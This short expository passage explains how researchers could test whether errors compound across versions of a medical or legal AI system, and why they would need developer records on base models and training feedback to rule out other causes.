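To show that errors compound in a medical or legal system, researchers would have to test every version on the same expert-labelled cases and find the same error becoming more common with each version. Outside researchers could do this for any product whose old versions are still available. But new data or a change to the system prompt could also raise the error rate, and to rule those out they would need the developer's records of which model each version started from and what feedback it was trained on.
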